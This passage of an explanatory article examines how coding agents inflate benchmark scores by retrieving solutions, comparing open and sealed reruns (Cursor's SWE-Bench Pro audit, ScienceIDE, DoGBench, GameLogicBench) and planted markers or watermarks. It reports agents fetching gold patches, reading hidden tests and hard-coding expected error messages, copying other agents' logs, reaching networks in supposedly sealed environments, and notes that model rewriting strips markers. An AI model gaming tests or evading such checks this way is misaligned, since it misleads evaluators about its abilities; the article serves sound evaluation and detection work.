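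Counting the runs as failures makes sense as a penalty for breaking a rule. Discarding them avoids assuming that the agent would have failed, but it leaves a different set of tasks for each agent. An agent that looks up solutions to the hardest tasks then gets an easier test. If evaluators want to know what the agent can do by itself, they have to rerun those tasks without access to the solution.

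## What do sealed reruns and planted markers add?

Evaluators can find out how much an agent's score depends on reachable copies by running the agent twice on the same tasks. In the open run, the agent can use the project history and the network. In the sealed run, the evaluators remove or block every copy they know of. The gap is the open score minus the sealed score.

Suppose an agent solves 400 of 500 tasks in the open run and 340 in the sealed one, a gap of 12 percentage points. Results vary between runs, so the agent might have solved 80 tasks only in the open run and 20 only in the sealed one. The gap estimates how much access changed the overall score, but it doesn't show which of the 80 successes came from copying and which from luck.

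Repeating each task many times helps only partly. If an agent solves a task in 9 of 10 open runs and 2 of 10 sealed runs, access probably made the difference in about 7 of its 9 open successes. The evaluators would still have to read the logs to find out which 7.

### Cursor's audit and rerun

Jain's study at Cursor combined a log audit with sealed reruns. Cursor sells one of the models in the study, Composer 2.5.

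The audit covered one run by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on each of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing model received the task description and the full log, but not whether the run had passed, so the result couldn't influence its verdict. It attributed 63% of the successes to retrieval and identified the sources. In 57% of all runs, successful or not, the agent had found the merged pull request or the fixed file on the public web, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the project history. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing model.

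One agent found a mirror page that showed the gold patch and the hidden tests. Another obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they checked for. In a task about jq, a tool for processing data files, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq. The environment was built after the bug was fixed, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that a fix already existed and went looking for it.

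For the sealed runs, Jain replaced the project history with a single commit, then restored the original history for grading. Jain also blocked network access except to a list of package registries, which agents need to install dependencies. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

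Jain also reran SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and effort setting | Open | Sealed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
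| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Sealing changed the ranking as well as the scores. Of the 18 configurations Jain listed, Composer 2.5 ranked ninth in the open runs and last in the sealed runs. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open runs but by only 6.0 in the sealed runs, so more than half of its apparent improvement disappeared.

Cursor had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem for Composer, which had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro. However, Jain also recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench, so the company benefits from doubts about public ones.

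### How many of the retrieved answers did the agent need?

Tasks on which Opus 4.8 retrieved the answer contributed about 55 points to its SWE-Bench Pro score, but sealing lowered the score by only 14 points. Suppose that in the sealed run it again solved every task it had solved without retrieval, which contributed 32 points, and again failed every task it had failed. Then the other 41 points of its sealed score came from tasks on which it had earlier retrieved the answer, so it solved about 74% of those tasks without the copy.

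Real runs are less consistent, but that variation can't change the conclusion much. Opus 4.8 failed tasks worth 13 points in the open run. Even if it solved all of them in the sealed run, at least 28 points of its sealed score must have come from tasks with retrieved answers, about half of the 55. The auditing model may also have overcounted retrieval. If only 50% of the successes had involved retrieval, the estimate would fall from 74% to 68%.

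Random variation is too small to explain the whole 14-point gap. With 731 tasks with independent outcomes, chance would rarely move the gap by more than 4 points in either direction. The same calculation for Multilingual gives a range of about 5 to 7 points for a single pair of runs, so chance could explain most of the gaps in the table if each is considered separately. But all 18 configurations scored lower in the sealed runs. If sealing made no difference, that would be as likely as 18 coin tosses all landing heads, or 1 in 262,144.

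Small comparisons can mislead. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 which files a fix would change, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 similar tasks from outside SWE-bench. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on the Verified tasks, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3 to +23. The experiment tested recall rather than retrieval, but a sealed rerun on 100 tasks would be similarly imprecise.

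### What else does sealing change?

Sealing an agent also blocks honest uses of the network and the project history, such as reading a library's documentation or finding out when a bug first appeared. Part of the gap may therefore have nothing to do with copied solutions.

This part seems to be small on SWE-Bench Pro, because some models, such as Opus 4.6, lose almost nothing there. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes a study in which Zheng and colleagues replaced the history with a single commit, blocked code-hosting sites, hid leftover answer files and disguised the task identifiers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell only from 49.98% to 49.11%, while GLM-5.2's fell from 78.80% to 57.32%. If these tasks required a lot of outside documentation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 should have lost more. But a model that rarely goes online would also lose little, so this doesn't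 settle how much honest help the other models lost.

Evaluators could measure how much of the score drop is unrelated to copying by using a control group of tasks that have no public solution, such as those built from private code. If sealing lowered an agent's score by 14 points on public tasks and 3 on equally difficult private ones, about 11 points of the public-task drop would be due to reachable copies.

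Sealing can also waste an agent's time. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a run in which the agent had to repair a video decoder in FFmpeg, a widely used media program. The agent recalled that a public fix existed and tried to download it. It retried the connection and searched the local project for later commits before working out the fix itself. If an agent has a limited number of steps, such searches leave fewer for the task. Telling the agent that the network is off might prevent them, but then the open and sealed runs would have different instructions.

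Instructions can affect the gap. Jain saw more attempts to retrieve answers when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. The open runs also used old environment images that still contained later commits, which SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed. The published gaps therefore may not apply to another evaluator's set-up.

The same is true of gaps from closing only one source of copies. *Claw-SWE-Bench* blocked the network both before and after the history clean-up, so the 8-point drop for Claude Opus 4.7 came from the history alone. Jain closed both the history and most of the network, yet the same model lost only 1.6 to 5.1 points on the same 300 tasks. The two studies used different agent software, and both drops include some random variation. Agents may also search the history more when they can't reach the web. If so, the separate effects of closing each source can't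 simply be added together.

### Seals that leak

If the agent can still reach a copy in the sealed run, the gap will be too small. Jain left package registries open, so an agent might still have installed a later release that contained the fix.

Test environments described as sealed may still have network access. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a collection of tasks from scientific software, declared its environments cut off from the network. A later inspection of 5,314 runs found 455 commands directed at the original projects. At least 21 of these commands succeeded, and 13 of the runs in which they did were counted as solved. Nineteen set-up scripts had switched the network setting to public without changing the task files, so anyone who checked only those files would have thought the runs were sealed. Evaluators should test the connection from inside the running environment.

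Project history can leak even after a careful clean-up. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes a set-up that deleted the fix and every later commit, then checked that none of them remained before starting the agent. A later audit found five runs in which the agent had read an older commit that changed a file in the gold patch. The clean-up had left these commits because they came before the task's starting point.

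Agents that share a machine can also copy from each other. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing software documentation. In an earlier version with network access, agents retrieved the pull request behind the task in 31% of runs, even though the researchers had disguised the project's identity. In another 6%, they copied from the logs of other agents on the same machine. Each run now gets a fresh environment that can contact only the model's provider.

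Evaluators could also use solutions from properly sealed runs to set a similarity cutoff for open runs. An agent can't retrieve the answer in a properly sealed run, so a close match must come from chance, the task description or memory. In the sealed version of DoGBench, an overlap detector flagged some patches, and human reviewers judged all of them to be false positives.

### GameLogicBench's comparison

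*GameLogicBench* compares open and sealed runs on a much smaller scale. It has 23 repository tasks, 20 of them from public projects, in which an agent rebuilds part of an existing game. In the sealed runs, Claude Opus 5 solved 10 of the 23 (43.5%), the best result of any configuration, and Kimi K3 solved 2 with the least successful of its three scaffolds.

The researchers reran five configurations with the network open, searched the logs for web addresses and commands, and examined what the agents had received. All four configurations that retrieved the original source code scored higher than in their sealed runs, and agents reused the code directly in the logs that people read.

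With only 23 tasks, each worth 4.3 points, luck can change a score a lot. When the researchers ran three configurations three times on all 72 of the benchmark's tasks, the standard deviation was about 4 points. On 23 tasks, the same instability would give a standard deviation of about 7 points for one run and 10 for the difference between two. A configuration would need to gain about five tasks to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. Chance alone would also produce four increases out of four 1 time in 16. The logs therefore provide stronger evidence of copying than the scores do. The prompts also differed, since only the sealed runs included a note that there was no internet access.

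### How a planted marker works

A planted marker might identify which answers an agent copied, which a sealed rerun can't do. A marker is a set of harmless, distinctive details that evaluators put into a copy of the solution. If those details appear in an agent's patch, they are evidence that the patch came from that copy.

Here is a marked version of `clean_isbn`, the function that removes hyphens from a book number:

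```python
def clean_isbn(text):
    kept = []
    for ch in text:
        if "-" != ch:
            kept.append(ch)
    return "".join(kept)
```

The evaluator has made three choices by tossing a coin. The function collects characters in a list instead of a string, puts the hyphen on the left of the comparison, and calls the result `kept` instead of `digits`. The hidden tests would accept any combination.

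The evaluator chooses the markers by coin toss because an agent could otherwise match them out of habit. Most programmers would write `ch != "-"`, and two agents running on the same model may make many of the same choices. When a coin toss decides between two options, an agent that hasn't seen the marked copy has at most a 1 in 2 chance of matching each choice, whatever its habits, and at most a 1 in 8 chance of matching all three.

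With 20 such choices, the chance of matching all of them is at most 1 in 1,048,576. An evaluator may want to allow for a few edits and accept k matches out of n. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a study of hidden marks in images, audio and video, gives the chance of an accidental match:

P(k, n) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 18 matches out of 20, this is (190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576, or about 1 in 5,000. Over 500 tasks, the evaluator should expect about 0.1 false matches.

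Such a guarantee is hard to get from testing alone. According to the same study, a detector would need to make no mistakes on 3,688 independent unmarked items to show that its false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Checking a patch against many markers raises the risk of a false accusation again, as *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves for marks in text. If an evaluator plants 100 copies with different markers and accepts 18 matches out of 20 with any one of them as evidence of copying, the chance of accusing an honest agent rises from 1 in 5,000 to as much as 1 in 50.

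A fresh marker also helps distinguish retrieval from recall, because the agent can't have memorised coin tosses made after its model was trained. A convincing match therefore shows that the agent got the code from the marked copy or something derived from it. Giving each run its own marker could also reveal copying between agents.

### Short fixes have little room for a marker

A ten-line fix may offer only about five arbitrary choices, and the probability of matching all five by chance is 1 in 32. That is far too high to accuse an agent based on one task, but evaluators can combine results from many tasks. Suppose they mark 100 solutions with five choices each. Allowing for habits and luck, an honest agent should average at most about 250 matches out of 500 and rarely exceed 272. An agent that copies 20 solutions word for word and matches half the remaining choices should have about 300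 matches. That total would be strong evidence that the agent copied some solutions, but it wouldn't show which ones.

Evaluators also can't mark most of the copies an agent might find, because they don't control the official fix on GitHub or other people's forks. They can mark a reference solution they wrote themselves, or leave a marked copy where an agent might look, but an agent that finds an unmarked copy will escape detection.

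### Do markers survive rewriting?

Most research on marked code aims instead to identify which model or owner the code came from, using a hidden pattern called a watermark. Researchers test whether the watermark survives when another model rewrites the code, which is close to what an agent would do to disguise a copied fix.

Watermarks can withstand simple edits fairly easily. *MATRIX* (2026) hides its watermark in two separate sets of features, so that one can survive if edits damage the other. It holds up well against renaming and rule-based refactoring, but rewriting by a language model is harder to withstand. *SWaRL* (2026) tested its watermark against rewriting by two small models, and its detector reached AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.88 on short Python exercises. AUROC is the probability that a marked program scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

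Stronger models remove more planted markers when they rewrite code. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), five models were asked to refactor watermarked Python files without changing their behaviour. The watermark survived in 32.8% of the files rewritten by GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the five, and less often in those rewritten by each of the other four. The paper attributes even GPT-3.5-turbo's result to incomplete rewriting rather than to the watermark's robustness.

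*RoCoMark* (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted only rewrites that still worked. This matches a benchmark, where a broken copy gets no credit. Across five models, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.74 and read 75.3% of the hidden bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The next table applies that survival rate to a marker with 20 choices, assuming each choice independently has a 75.3% chance of matching after a rewrite.

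| Matches required | Chance of a match without copying | Rewritten copies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.3% |
| 18 of 20 | About 1 in 5,000 | 10% |
| 15 of 20 | About 1 in 48 | 63% |

With 20 choices, an evaluator must either miss most rewritten copies or accept a high risk of false matches. With 100 choices, requiring 70 matches would catch about 90% of rewritten copies, with a false-match rate of about 1 in 25,000, but only a large patch has room for that many choices. The choices also probably don't survive independently, since some rewrites change nearly everything and others very little, so the real results could differ considerably from the table.

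A marker in the program's behaviour, such as a 40-character limit that the task doesn't require, might survive rewriting better than one in the code's wording.

### Marked benchmarks and traps for agents

Researchers have also marked benchmarks to detect whether models were trained on them. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) rewords the questions with a model that slightly favours words from a secret list. The list contains half the vocabulary and changes with the preceding words. Models scored about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals, so the watermark did little damage to the benchmark.

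Another method, STAMP, publishes one rewording of a benchmark, keeps others private, and tests whether the public version is more predictable to a model, which would suggest that the model was trained on it. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) found that STAMP's false-positive rate can exceed the rate it is supposed to guarantee. The test assumes that all the versions are equally predictable, on average, to an uncontaminated model, but one wording may be more natural than another. Tossing a coin for each marker avoids this kind of assumption.

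Both methods look for traces of training, so neither can show that an agent opened a file during a test. To detect that, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recommend planting hidden random values, called canary tokens, in every source that an agent might read to cheat. If an agent reproduces a token, evaluators should not trust its score. The paper reports no experiment.

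*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) comes closer to a practical test. It adds traps, including hidden solutions, to 89 command-line tasks and records whether agents access them. An agent that cheats in another way counts as honest. The benchmark doesn't trace details from the planted files into the agent's code, so it can show that an agent accessed the files but not whether it used what it read.

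No one appears to have published an experiment that plants a marked solution where a coding agent can find it and then checks the agent's patch for the marker. Such an experiment would need some agents that copy the marked solution directly, some that rewrite it, and some that never have access to it. It would also need fixes of realistic length, because a marker that works in a 300-line program may not fit in a two-line repair.
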